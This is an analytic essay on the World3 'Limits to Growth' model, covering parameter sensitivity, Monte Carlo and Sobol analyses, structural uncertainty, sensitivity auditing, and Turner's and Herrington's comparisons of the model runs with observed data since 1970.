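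A date at least lets other people check the claim. In *Is global collapse imminent?*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2014) rejected the peak-oil argument and promised to admit in 2016 that he was wrong if Turner proved right. He did not need to, because industrial output per person was beginning to exceed the standard run in the data that Heath and colleagues compiled up to 2017, which also means that Castro was right about the date.

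The missed date does not refute the behaviour mode, because the same model with slightly different numbers puts the peak decades later. But this flexibility also makes the theory harder to test. If a supporter can answer every missed date by adjusting a parameter, observations count against the theory only after some outer limit has passed. The 1972 book set a limit of a hundred years, but even that depends on the numbers. In the reduced calculation, with the slow growth of run A and twice the original resources, resource scarcity would not stop capital growing until after 2100. Pollution or food shortages might stop it earlier, but that too depends on estimated quantities.

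### Prediction or illustration

Much of the argument about sensitivity is about what kind of claim the 1972 team was making. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, distinguish models that represent something measurable from models that illustrate an idea, and they put World3 in the second group. They argue that it made the team's understanding of feedback and delay vivid to readers and could show some possible futures, but could not predict what would happen. They criticize *The Limits to Growth* for presenting the model as something more scientific, which led critics to attack an illustrative model as if it were predictive.

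The 1972 book contains evidence for both sides. Castro compares a passage on page 94 with the back cover. The passage says that "In terms of exact predictions, the output is not meaningful" and that the data would not support a forecast even of total world food production in 2015. It adds that understanding the causes and limits of growth is still vitally important. The back cover describes a world of ruined industry, catastrophic population decline and irreversible pollution, and says, "This is the world that the computer forecasts." Castro fairly blames the publishers for the cover, but most buyers would have read it before page 94.

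The modellers also blurred the distinction between prediction and illustration. When critics said that the equations for pollution rested on opinion, Meadows replied that the numbers were good because the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970, according to Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976). That is a defence of a predictive model, since an illustration would not need to fit the data. Hayes recounts that Forrester, testifying before a congressional committee in the 1970s, recommended curtailing investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Hayes argues that anyone who uses a model to justify such a painful measure must expect very high standards of rigour, whether he calls the curves predictions or illustrations. He concludes that World3 is "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

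The team consistently replied that the graphs show dynamic tendencies, or behaviour modes, and that critics who found the numbers unreliable had missed the point. This answers the objection that the model gets the population of 2030 wrong, but not Vermeulen and De Jongh's claim that small changes in the parameters remove the collapse itself.

The stronger the claim based on a model, the less sensitive its results can be to parameter changes. Edmonds and Gershenson discuss an illustration by the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed black and white counters at random on a grid and moved each one that had too few neighbours of its own colour. The counters separated into blocks even when each needed only about 30 percent of its neighbours to match. Schelling wanted to refute the assumption that segregation must come from strong prejudice, and one working example was enough to do that, without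 data about any city. A single World3 run with overshoot can likewise refute the assumption that growth always adjusts smoothly to its limits, and run A does not change that.

But Meadows and colleagues called a sudden decline the most probable result of continued growth. A claim about probability requires knowing how the model behaves across all plausible parameter values, and neither ten published scenarios nor one adverse combination of three parameters can establish that. Turner's date also required numbers accurate enough to distinguish a peak in 2015 from one in 2050. The sensitivity studies are therefore relevant to the 1972 book even if it was never meant to predict particular numbers.

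Edmonds and Gershenson go too far when they infer from Vermeulen and De Jongh that the team must have "tuned" the sensitive parameters to get the published results. Sensitivity shows that other values would have given other results, but not that anyone chose the values to get a particular outcome. The team had reasons to adjust its numbers to the growth of 1900 to 1970, and doing so would produce fast growth whether or not the modellers hoped for a later collapse. Edmonds and Gershenson also consider it somewhat unfair that other modellers discredited World3 for lacking rigour, since the alternatives were no more valid or general.

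Some defenders now argue that an illustration can become a prediction as the event it depicts approaches. *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, a blog post, says that models give only a qualitative picture of the distant future, but that a collapse close at hand could be forecast like the path of a tropical storm. A shorter horizon does help, because errors in a growth rate have less time to compound. An error of one percentage point changes the projected size of the economy by about 64 percent over fifty years but by only 5 percent over five. But storm forecasters can also test their methods on thousands of earlier storms, while World3 has no earlier collapse of the industrial world to be tested on. Being closer to the date therefore improves knowledge of the economy's current state but does not test the equations that describe its fall.

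## What happens when all parameters vary at once

The first test of World3 across the plausible values of all its parameters apparently came 47 years after the book, when Heath and colleagues ran the model a million times. Their subtitle summarizes the result: "Sensitivity is high, but trends are stable".

### Why one-at-a-time tests miss interactions

A test that changes one parameter measures that parameter's effect only at the current values of the others. Two parameters interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as in the simplified resource arithmetic used earlier.

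| Assumptions | Capital stops growing around |
|---|---|
| Original resource stock, use grows by 4% a year | 2020 |
| Twice the stock, use grows by 4% a year | 2037 |
| Original stock, use grows by 1% a year | 2066 |
| Twice the stock, use grows by 1% a year | 2117 |

Doubling the stock delays the end of growth by 17 years, and slower growth delays it by 46 years. Someone who had tested each change separately would add the delays and expect growth to end in 2083. With both changes, it ends in 2117, 34 years later than expected and after the end of World3's simulation.

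*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) compares the one-at-a-time method to testing a scaffold made of several ladders by shaking one ladder at a time, and adds that the method explores only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. If each of the nine most sensitive parameters that Vermeulen and De Jongh identified can vary within a fixed range, all the one-at-a-time tests lie inside a nine-dimensional ball around the central values that fills 0.6 percent of the space of combinations.

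A Monte Carlo analysis varies all the parameters at once. The analyst gives each parameter a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each value is. The computer draws a random value for every parameter, runs the model and records the result, then repeats this many times with new draws. The spread of the results measures how much the uncertainty in the parameters affects the model's output.

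### A million runs and their assumed spreads

Heath and colleagues rewrote the World3 program from the 1974 technical volume in C++ and checked that it reproduced the published standard run. They then needed a standard deviation, a measure of spread, for each parameter. Where the 1974 volume contained enough data, they calculated one. Elsewhere they assigned a percentage of the parameter's normal value according to the number of sources behind it:

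- 15 to 20 percent for a single source or intuition
- 10 to 15 percent for two or three sources
- 5 to 10 percent for three or more

They admit in a footnote that the assigned values are "essentially arbitrary", chosen to vary the parameters without changing them by orders of magnitude. They point out that nobody can calculate a standard deviation from a single data point.

Table functions needed a different treatment because each table has many points. For each point, the team estimated a spread from the data nearby, giving distant data less weight. In every run, they drew one random number and moved every point in the table to the matching percentile of its own distribution. If the number was 0.2, every point moved to its 20th percentile, about 0.84 standard deviations below its original position. The curve could move up or down, and further where the data were more scattered, but it kept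 roughly the shape the modellers had drawn.

This matters for $F$, the share of capital needed to obtain resources. Suppose its table had a standard deviation of 20 percent at every point. A run that drew a curve two standard deviations below the original would make $F$ 40 percent lower everywhere. By the earlier arithmetic, with resource use growing by 4 percent a year, capital would stop growing around 2024 instead of 2020. If extraction stayed cheap because people found substitutes, the curve would be flat, and this procedure practically never draws a flat curve.

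The assigned spreads are also narrow compared with what the modellers thought possible. Donella Meadows had written that estimates of the physical limits could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. With a bell-shaped distribution and a spread of 20 percent, a doubling is five standard deviations from the centre, and a million draws would on average contain fewer than one value that high. If the initial resource stock had this spread, the double-resources run would probably not be among the million, although the 1972 team took it seriously enough to publish it.

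More runs cannot compensate for this. With a million runs, chance alone would shift an estimated share of 5 percent by only about 0.02 percentage points, but the estimate could still be far off if the chosen distributions were wrong.

### How much the numbers and the shapes varied

The exact numbers were very uncertain. Heath and colleagues normalised each variable's standard deviation by dividing it by that variable's 1970 value in the standard run.

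| Variable | Largest normalised standard deviation | When |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent pollution | 3.6 | 2030 to 2060 |
| Industrial output per person | 0.54 | Around 2000 |
| Population | 0.43 | Around 2070 |
| Death rate | 0.41 | 2040 |
| Food per person | 0.25 | Fairly steady throughout |
| Resources remaining | 0.20 | Around 2020 |
| Birth rate | 0.16 | Fairly steady throughout |

Dividing by the 1970 value makes some of these figures look larger than they would if divided by the variable's level at the time. For population, 0.43 means about 1.5 billion people, which is 43 percent of the 1970 population but about a fifth of the standard run's peak of roughly 7 billion. The range is still wide, since the middle 90 percent of the runs in 2030 span a range of 3.76 billion people.

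The death rate spikes around 2040, when population starts to fall, so the severity of the decline varies widely between runs. Later the runs move closer together again. Most end with around 3.5 billion people, while resources and industrial output approach zero. These two variables cannot fall below zero, which partly explains why their late values are similar across runs.

In this analysis, the mean and median populations are both well below the population in the published standard run, which was therefore on the optimistic side.

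The shapes of the curves varied much less. Of 100 population curves that the team plotted, most resembled the standard run's, although some exceeded ten billion people. One stayed low throughout, and two rose slowly until 2100 without a sudden fall. Heath and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of all runs produced "nearly identically shaped trend lines". They concluded that favourable futures without a change of policy are possible in the model but unlikely.

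Their evidence for the 95 percent is that the percentile lines resemble one another and do not drastically diverge. At each date, a percentile line marks the value that a given share of runs stay below. Different runs may supply that value from year to year, so the line need not follow any single run. If half the runs rose while the other half fell, and the two halves later swapped places, the percentile lines could stay flat even though no run did.

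The percentile lines rule out a large group of prosperous runs. Even the 95th percentile of population follows a course like the standard run's, so few runs can have stayed far above that course. But the lines do not show how many runs collapsed and how many declined mildly or levelled off early. Counting the collapses would require a definition, such as a fall of at least a third from the peak within 50 years.

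### Independent draws and constant policies

The analysis drew every parameter independently. This affects the probability of combinations like Vermeulen and De Jongh's run A, which averted the population collapse by changing three industrial parameters by 10 percent each. If each parameter has a spread of 10 percent, the chance of drawing a change at least that large in the required direction is 16 percent for any one of them. The chance of drawing all three is 0.4 percent if the draws are independent, but 16 percent if the parameters always move together.

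Nobody knows how closely the parameters move together in reality. For example, a society that grows richer might consume more of its output and replace machines sooner, which would make two of run A's changes more likely to occur together. The low probability of the favourable runs therefore depends partly on an assumption the team made for convenience.

Drawing parameters independently can also overstate the uncertainty in the results. Modellers fitting the growth of 1900 to 1970 would offset an error in one industrial parameter by adjusting another, but independent random draws don't include such corrections. Heath and colleagues acknowledge that discarding runs that depart drastically from history would make the results more accurate, but they kept those runs because there were few. A stricter comparison with past growth would probably have removed more runs and narrowed the spread.

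Policy stayed the same in all million runs because the analysis covers only the standard run, in which people keep the behaviour and technology of the 1970s whatever happens. The team proposed an extension that would introduce stabilising policies in a randomly drawn year, to reflect uncertainty about when society might respond. Without it, the 95 percent applies only to a world that never changes course and is not the probability of a collapse in the real world.

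### When the equations are wrong

Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in a model's equations, while structural uncertainty concerns the equations themselves, including which relations they leave out. A Monte Carlo analysis of parameters cannot detect a structural error, because all the runs share it.

The safety model for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada illustrates the difference. As Saltelli and colleagues recount, the modellers assumed that water would seep through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. A radioactive isotope from atmospheric bomb tests was then found at the depth of the store, which implied a speed of about three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water could run through cracks. No amount of sampling within the assumed range would have come close to the actual speed, because the top of the range was about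 3,000 times too low.

Heath and colleagues acknowledge that World3 is "nearly guaranteed to produce a 'collapse'" because it has no explicit sector for renewable resources. This omission greatly weakens their main finding, because all the runs share it.

Adding a renewable supply to the simplified arithmetic can change the behaviour mode, and a difference of one percentage point in that supply's growth rate can determine whether it does. Suppose renewable sources meet 5 percent of resource needs in 1970, and total needs grow by 4 percent a year. If the renewable supply grows by 8 percent a year, capital stops growing around 2027. If it grows by 9 percent, renewables meet all needs by about 2030, with 46 percent of the original stock still in the ground, and resources never stop growth.

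The example assumes that renewable supply takes no extra capital, can replace every material and has no limit. It also leaves out pollution and food, which could end growth instead. Heath and colleagues cite an energy model by Dale and colleagues (2012) in which total energy production falls sharply after 2060 despite strong growth in renewables. With a renewable sector, the outcome therefore depends on costs and growth rates, which researchers can study, but the sector does not guarantee a good outcome.

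### Influential parameters and dominant loops

A Monte Carlo analysis measures total uncertainty but does not by itself identify its main causes. *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* (Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti, 2021) looked for these causes with two methods suited to models with many parameters.

The Morris method still changes one parameter at a time, but it does so from many random starting points. If a parameter has the same effect everywhere, it acts simply. If the effect varies, the parameter interacts with others or its effect is nonlinear, and the method cannot tell which. The Sobol method can measure interactions, at the cost of many more runs. It divides the variance of the output $Y$ (the square of its standard deviation) among the parameters. Two indices describe the influence of a parameter $X_i$:

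$$S_i = \frac{V\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{V(Y)} \qquad\qquad S_i^{T} = 1 - \frac{V\left(E[Y \mid X_{-i}]\right)}{V(Y)}$$

Here $V$ is a variance, $E$ is an average, and $X_{-i}$ stands for all the parameters except $X_i$. The first index measures the parameter's effect alone, and the second also includes every interaction involving it. In the formula $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$, with independent inputs that each have mean 0 and variance 1, the first index is 1/3 for either input and the second is 2/3. The difference of 1/3 comes from their interaction.

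Presentation slides by Du Plessix (2021), *Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models*, list the most influential parameters as desired family size, life expectancy, the lifetime of industrial capital, the share of output consumed, the capital-output ratio, the fraction of land harvested and the delay before pollution takes effect. All but the last are also among the nine that Vermeulen and De Jongh found with a simpler test in 1976. Jochaud Du Plessix and colleagues say that some early analyses, particularly Vermeulen and De Jongh's, reached incorrect conclusions because they assessed the parameters too generically, but the 1976 list of sensitive parameters has held up well.

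The team also examined which feedback loops control the model at each moment. A loop is dominant when it determines the shape of the curve, and the dominant loop can change during a run. One way to find the dominant loop is to switch a loop off and see whether the behaviour changes, as Huang, Howley and Duggan describe in *The Ford Method*.

A more mathematical way to identify the dominant loop uses eigenvalues, numbers that describe whether a system near its current state grows, shrinks or oscillates. For industrial capital on its own, the eigenvalue is the growth rate $g$ from the earlier formula, 11.1 percent from investment minus 7.1 percent from depreciation. Strengthening the investment loop by 1 percent raises $g$ by 0.11 percentage points, while strengthening the depreciation loop by 1 percent lowers it by 0.07, so investment dominates at first. As resources run down, rising extraction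 costs weaken the investment loop until depreciation becomes dominant at $F \approx 0.39$.

Du Plessix found the same mechanism in the capital and resource sectors. The industrial growth loop makes them unstable, and scarce resources cause the decline by reducing investment. In the other sectors, food mainly determines mortality, living standards determine births, and land degradation determines food production in the long run. A reinforcing pollution loop appears only in the second half of the simulation. She concluded that the 1972 team had explained its model's dynamics correctly.

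At the time of those slides, she was still extending the loop analysis from separate sectors to the whole model. Some of World3's most important causal chains cross sectors, such as the one from industrial pollution through damaged soil to hunger. Her results so far are a reply to critics who suspected that the modellers did not understand their own program, but they do not show whether the real economy has the same loops.

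### What the 2026 paper adds

Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) adjusted 54 of World3's constants together to fit 22 historical series from 1960 to 2020. Their System Dynamics Conference paper, *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, has two results relevant to uncertainty analysis, although it is not an uncertainty analysis itself.

The historical data could not determine some of the constants. Pollution never rose far enough to affect mortality in the model, for example, so the data could not show how strong that effect was. The search also found several sets of constants that each fit better than any similar set. Starting from World3's original values, it reached an error score of 0.826, and the best of fifteen other starting points gave 0.803. Sets of constants that fit the past almost equally well may differ in their forecasts, which is another reason to vary parameters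 in combinations that agree with history.

Some mismatches remained after the adjustment. After 2000, industrial output per person grew more slowly in the fitted model than in the data, which Costa-Alves and colleagues attribute to the model's fixed capital-output ratio and lack of productivity growth. Proved reserves of resources grew over the period, while the model's stock could only fall. When mismatches remain after a search over a model's constants, the equations are a likely cause, although unsuitable data can have the same effect.

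The team then used an optimiser to find how society could divide industrial output from 2000 to 2100 to reach the best compromises between human welfare and ecological footprint. All of these policies invested less in industry than the baseline, but none stopped the decline in resources. The team attributes this to the lack of substitution in the model. They state that overshoot and collapse follow "from the feedback structure rather than from parameter tuning", and call the same structure a source of bias. Their statement is a reasonable interpretation of the model but not a test of it, because neither the calibration nor the policy search tried a different structure.

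### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity analysis takes the model as given. Saltelli and colleagues propose extending it to sensitivity auditing, which also examines how the modellers framed the question, where their assumptions came from and how people use the results. They give seven rules:

1. Watch for models that serve as rhetoric.
2. Hunt for hidden assumptions.
3. Check whether anyone has understated the uncertainty of the inputs to make the result look firm.
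4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the model open enough for others to reproduce its results.
6. Do the right sums, which matters more than doing the sums right.
7. Concentrate on the main question and vary all the assumptions together.

Following the second rule can reveal uncertainty that varying parameters would miss. A Dutch institute calculated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. Auditors later identified 35 assumptions behind the figure. They ranked one as the most influential, the assumption that magnetic fields from power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had asked the institute to make. Varying the other inputs would have produced a margin of error around the estimate without showing that the true number might be zero.

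World3 assumes that the economy depends on a stock of resources it cannot replace, that one pollutant can represent all pollutants, and that people's behaviour does not change. An auditor would check these assumptions before checking whether capital lasts 14 years or 15.

For the third rule, Saltelli and colleagues quote the econometrician Edward Leamer, who considered a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful. The stable trends in World3 meet the second condition, but it is doubtful that they meet the first, because the parameters were varied only narrowly and within a single set of equations.

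The seventh rule suggests a better experiment, in which the computer randomly draws the scenario as well as the parameters, rather than keeping to one scenario. Some runs would have twice the resources, some a renewable sector, and some a change of policy in a random year. Someone would still have to choose probabilities for these alternatives, and the data could not settle them. But readers could see how much of the final percentage came from evidence and how much from the chosen probabilities.

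Auditing also ranks assumptions by their pedigree, a score for the quality of the evidence behind them. The assumptions that most need attention have a weak pedigree and a strong effect on the result. Heath and colleagues used a crude version of this score when they counted sources to set their spreads. In the double-resources run, the link between pollution and soil fertility would be an obvious assumption to examine, because it causes much of the hunger and nobody in 1970 had experience of pollution at the levels where it takes effect.

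The method can also be abused. Saltelli and colleagues note that tobacco companies exaggerated uncertainty to deny that smoking was harmful, and that demands for transparency can be used to delay regulation. An auditor who lists doubtful assumptions in World3 therefore also has to show that a plausible alternative would change the model's conclusion.

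## How the runs compare with observed data

Running World3 a million times shows how much its results can vary, but only data from after 1970 can show whether the world has followed any of them. For about thirty years hardly anyone made the comparison. In every run published in *The Limits to Growth*, the economy is still growing in 2000, yet many critics repeated that the book had forecast a collapse by then. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) found this false claim in journals, textbooks and a 2002 report from the United Nations Environment Programme.

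In the best-known empirical test, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of five commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990, and lost. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) points out that nobody from the World3 team took part, that the model does not simulate commodity prices, and that Ehrlich would have won over some other ten-year periods. A fair comparison needs quantities that correspond to the model's variables and a reason for choosing the period.

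### Proxies, alignment and the size of a gap

Population, births and deaths can be compared directly with official statistics. The other variables need a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one. The two main comparisons are Turner's and Herrington's (2021). Herrington's journal article, *Update to limits to growth*, is based on the thesis she wrote under her earlier name, Branderhorst.

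| Model variable | Turner | Herrington |
|---|---|---|
| Food per person | Calories supplied | Calories supplied |
| Industrial output per person | UN index of industrial production | Index of industrial production; investment in buildings, machines and infrastructure |
| Services per person | Electricity use; adult literacy; youth literacy | UN Education Index; spending on health and on education as shares of GDP |
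| Resources remaining | Fossil fuels, with a low and a high estimate of the original stock | The same, plus a second pair of estimates |
| Persistent pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon dioxide in the air; discarded plastic |
| Human welfare | Not included | UN Human Development Index |
| Ecological footprint | Not included | Global Footprint Network's estimate |

The choice of proxy can determine how well a run appears to match the data. Electricity use and literacy, two proxies for services, had diverged by about 20 percent by 2000, so the standard run's services were either 5 percent too low or 30 percent too high, depending on the proxy. For resources, Turner assumed that metals would never run short and that one fuel could fully replace another. He used a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules for the original energy stock and a high estimate of 150,000.

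Proxies also come in different units from the model's variables, so analysts multiply each series by a constant to make it equal the model's value in a chosen year, usually 1970 for Turner and 1990 for Herrington. This scaling also removes from the comparison any error that had built up before that year.

For carbon dioxide, the analyst also has to subtract a baseline, because World3 sets pollution at zero in 1900. Turner subtracted 300 parts per million. The concentration above that baseline rises from about 26 in 1970 to about 70 in 2000, a factor of 2.7, and the standard run is about 15 percent too high. With Herrington's baseline of 297, the same measurements rise by a factor of only 2.5, and the standard run is 23 percent too high. The change of three parts per million in the baseline moves the run outside Turner's tolerance of 20 percent.

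Both authors summarise the gap over a whole period with the normalised root mean square deviation, or NRMSD. If $m_i$ is the model's value and $o_i$ the observed value at the $i$-th of $n$ dates, then

$$\text{NRMSD} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - o_i)^2}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i}$$

Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling and gives large gaps extra weight. Dividing by the average observation allows comparison of variables with different units. Suppose the observations are 100, 110 and 120 and the model gives 100, 115 and 135. The gaps are 0, 5 and 15, and their mean square is 83.3, whose square root is 9.1. Dividing by the average observation, 110, gives an NRMSD of 8.3 percent.

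Turner and Herrington also report two gaps for the end of the period. The first is between the final values, which differ by 12.5 percent in the example. The second is between the latest rates of change, where the model's last step is +20 and the observed step is +10, a gap of 100 percent. Both authors accept an NRMSD or final-value gap of up to 20 percent and a rate-of-change gap of up to 50 percent, based on their judgement of how accurate global data can be. The example passes on the first two measures but fails badly on the third, which is where a separation between two curves shows up earliest.

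### Turner's comparisons with the 1972 runs

Turner compared three runs from the original book with data from 1970 to 2000. He left out the years before 1970 because the modellers had used them to calibrate the model. The table shows how far each run differed from the data in 2000, as a percentage of the observed value, with positive numbers where the run was too high.

| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
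|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Persistent pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run fits best overall, with an NRMSD below 20 percent for everything except the death rate. The technology run fits births better but gives twice the observed food per person and less than half the observed pollution.

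This result is less impressive than it looks. The two runs that fit the data less well assume that the world adopted drastic pollution control from the mid-1970s, and one of them also assumes perfect birth control and a limit on industrial growth. It was clear without a model that this had not happened. Turner himself calls the comparison as much a test of the scenarios as of World3.

Turner nevertheless took the fit as some evidence that the equations were sound. He argued that because the sectors of World3 affect one another, a serious flaw in one would spread and cause mismatches in several variables. His own table contains a counterexample. The run's birth rate is 15 percent too high and its death rate 40 percent too high, yet its population is exactly right because the two errors offset each other. He also reports that the original team, when revising the model in 1992, found pairs of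 errors in both the population and agriculture sectors that tended to cancel out.

The interactions that cause the collapse had also barely started by 2000. Between 76 and 91 percent of Turner's energy stock was left, and in that range World3 keeps the share of capital needed for extraction at its minimum of 5 percent. Pollution had roughly tripled since 1970, which shortens lives in the model by about 0.2 percent. A serious flaw in either relation would therefore have had little effect on the rest of the model by then.

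In a 2014 update, Turner extended the series to 2010 and again found the standard run closest, though carbon dioxide was rising more slowly than the run's pollution. The update drew largely on *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?*, in which he had dated the collapse to about 2015. But his figures for industrial output, the variable that was supposed to turn down first, ended in 2007. That was eight years before he expected the downturn, and too early to include the financial crisis.

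### Herrington's comparison with the 2004 runs

Herrington used World3-03, the 2004 version of the model, and added the double-resources run to the comparison. Most of her data series start in 1990 and end between 2015 and 2020. In her thesis, written under the name Branderhorst and supervised by Turner, she wrote that she expected the standard run to fit best again. It did not, and she reported that the data contradicted her hypothesis.

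Each cell of the table gives the percentage gap in the final value, followed by the percentage gap in the rate of change over the last five years. Industrial output has two pairs of figures because she used two proxies for it.

| Variable | Standard run | Double resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 / −42 | −5 / −28 | −5 / −25 | −11 / −52 |
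| Birth rate | −17 / 55 | −10 / −4 | −10 / −3 | −22 / −61 |
| Death rate | 15 / −12 | 8 / −6 | 6 / −7 | 11 / −9 |
| Food per person | −15 / −342 | −14 / −279 | −12 / −193 | −10 / −275 |
| Industrial output per person | −11, 3 / −107, −90 | −7, 13 / −64, 5 | −6, 13 / −62, 8 | −9, 2 / −108, −95 |
| Human welfare | −4 / −152 | −2 / −62 | −1 / −40 | −1 / −67 |

The final values in all four runs are close to the observed data. Only pollution, which the table leaves out, had an NRMSD above 20 percent. Every run's final pollution value was at least 64 percent too high against one of the two proxies and about 20 percent too low against the other. Herrington ranked the runs by counting how often each was the closest fit. Every run in a tie got a point, and no run got a point for the two variables that none matched within the limits. The technology run scored seven, the double-resources run six, the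 standard run four and the stabilized-world run three.

Judging by the gaps Herrington published between the runs and the data, the death rate, pollution and resources fit all four runs about equally well, which probably gave each run three of its points. Without those points, the technology run scores four, the double-resources run three, and the other two one and zero. The technology run leads only because of human welfare, where its rate of change was 40 percent off the observed rate, compared with 62 percent for the double-resources run. Herrington warns that another year or two of data could reverse this order.

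The ranking leaves out variables that no run matched, although they may be the most informative about the model. A gap in the rate of change below −100 percent means that the run and the data moved in opposite directions, as they did for food per person in all four runs. Herrington correctly notes that such percentages become very large when the observed change is small, but a small change does not explain why every run has the wrong sign.

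Herrington wrote in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that she could not name another model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. That is too generous for the version she tested. The modelling team had recalibrated it to data up to about 1990, she aligned many of the series at that year, and the runs date from 2004. Turner's comparison is a better test of a long forecast because it uses the 1972 runs, which could not have been adjusted to later events.

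### Why the closest run changed

Turner did not include the double-resources run, so he could not have found that it fitted best. There was already some evidence in his data that a run with more resources might fit, since the high estimate of the energy stock agreed very well with the technology run, which assumes practically unlimited resources.

The observed economy was also still growing at the end of Herrington's data, when industrial output per person in her version of the standard run had almost stopped growing or was already falling, depending on the proxy. The double-resources run matched one of the two proxies to within 5 percent. This is the clearest evidence in either study for preferring one run to another, and it concerns when depletion begins to affect the economy.

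The technology run scored well in Herrington's study because its additional technology had had little time to affect the results. In the 2004 book, this run has the same resources as the double-resources run, and the technology takes effect only gradually. Herrington notes that the two runs hardly differ before 2020. In the 1972 version, the technologies arrived in 1975 and had 25 years to move the run away from Turner's data. The difference between the two studies therefore comes from the change in the run, not from the world moving from one path to another.

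Heath and colleagues compared the 1972 standard run with data up to 2017. They found that the actual population was about 11 percent higher than in the run, while births and especially deaths were lower. Far more resources remained than in the run, although they used the same low and high estimates of the original stock as Turner, who had considered the low estimate a close match in 2010. For industrial output they used GDP per person, which includes shops, banks and other services. GDP alone would be weak evidence for their finding that industrial output was beginning to exceed the standard run, but Herrington's narrower industrial proxies also show continued growth.

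### Why agreement during growth says little about collapse

A model that is wrong about the future can fit the past very well if the past consists of steady growth. Three imaginary economies show how well. All start at 1 and grow by about 5 percent a year at first. The first never slows down, the second levels off at a ceiling of 100, and the third lives off a finite stock and declines as the stock runs out:

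$$y_1 = e^{0.05t} \qquad y_2 = \frac{100}{1 + 99e^{-0.05t}} \qquad y_3 = e^{0.05t}\left(\frac{1.005}{1 + 0.005e^{0.05t}}\right)^2$$

The second curve is called a logistic. The third has the bell shape that the geologist M. King Hubbert used for oil production.

| Year | Growth without limit | Levelling off | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 60 | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.8 |
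| 80 | 54.6 | 35.5 | 34.0 |
| 100 | 148 | 60 | 49 |
| 150 | 1,808 | 95 | 18 |

After 40 years the first two curves differ by about 6 percent, but after 100 years one is at 148 and the other at 60. Suppose the real economy follows the second curve, and an analyst tests the other two against it at ten-year intervals up to year 40. The unlimited growth curve has an NRMSD of about 6 percent, well within the 20 percent tolerance. The curve that ends in decline has an NRMSD below 0.1 percent, so the analyst would report that it matches almost perfectly, even though the economy will not collapse.

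Heath and colleagues write that an exponential function fitted to the data would, like World3, have matched population and industrial output so far, but would explain nothing about the causes.

Turner's best reply is that World3 has to match eight variables at once, which is harder than matching one. This is a fair point, and the model clearly did better than simple extrapolation on population. At its 1970 growth rate of 2.1 percent a year, world population would have reached 6.7 billion in 2000, about 10 percent too many, whereas the standard run was almost exactly right. But neither Turner nor Herrington systematically compared the model with extrapolation. An NRMSD of 10 percent is a success only if extending the old trend gives a larger error, such as 30 percent. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the agreement is due to the feedback loops and how much to the fact that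 most things kept growing.

Turner also used the forty years of agreement to rebut critics who had changed a few parameters and got a different future, arguing that an over-sensitive model could not have forecast that period correctly. But the critics' changes had their largest effects in the twenty-first century, so agreement up to 2010 cannot show how sensitive the model's results for 2050 are to those changes.

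### Observations that would separate the runs

The scenarios differ more in what causes their declines than in their curves up to now, so data about causes would be the most useful. Dates alone are hard to use, partly because they are stated loosely. Herrington expects growth to halt within "the next decade or so" in her journal article, within two decades in the Club of Rome article, and within the next few decades in the abstract of her thesis. Her forecast therefore couldn't be proved wrong until well after 2040.

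The standard run has the earliest testable prediction, that industrial output per person would turn down around 2015. This did not happen, so the run's timing was wrong. Its later predictions, a rising death rate from 2020 and a falling population from about 2030, are less useful as tests because both can occur without a collapse.

Deaths per thousand people rise when a population gets older, even if nobody dies younger. If a population has stopped growing and its life expectancy is 75, 13.3 people per thousand die each year. A younger, growing population with the same life expectancy has a lower rate. The pandemic that began in 2020, which World3 does not model, also raised deaths just when the standard run shows an increase. Life expectancy, measured over several years, would be a better indicator.

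A peak in population is similarly ambiguous. Turner extrapolated birth and death rates from data up to 2000 and found that they would meet in about 2030, give or take a decade, because births were falling. In the standard run, population peaks at almost the same time because deaths are rising. Population might therefore peak when the model predicted, but because of falling births rather than rising deaths.

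The share of capital needed to obtain resources is a more direct test, because it causes the standard run's decline. Turner's 2014 paper estimates this share from the energy return on investment, the energy an oilfield delivers for each unit of energy spent on production. If machines use about as much energy in the oil industry as elsewhere, the share of capital is roughly one divided by this return. Estimates of the return at the time were 10 to 20, which gave a share of 5 to 10 percent. About half of conventional oil was gone, and World3's table gives 10 percent at that level of depletion. Turner took this as confirmation of the mechanism.

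But the table also gives 5 percent when resources are plentiful, so the estimate fits both a curve that has begun to rise and one that is still flat. The later part of the curve is more informative. In the earlier calculation, industrial capital stops growing when extraction takes 39 percent of capital, which corresponds to an energy return of only about 2.6. If the average return for the whole energy supply, including whatever replaces oil, fell towards 5 and kept falling, that would be strong evidence for the standard run's mechanism.

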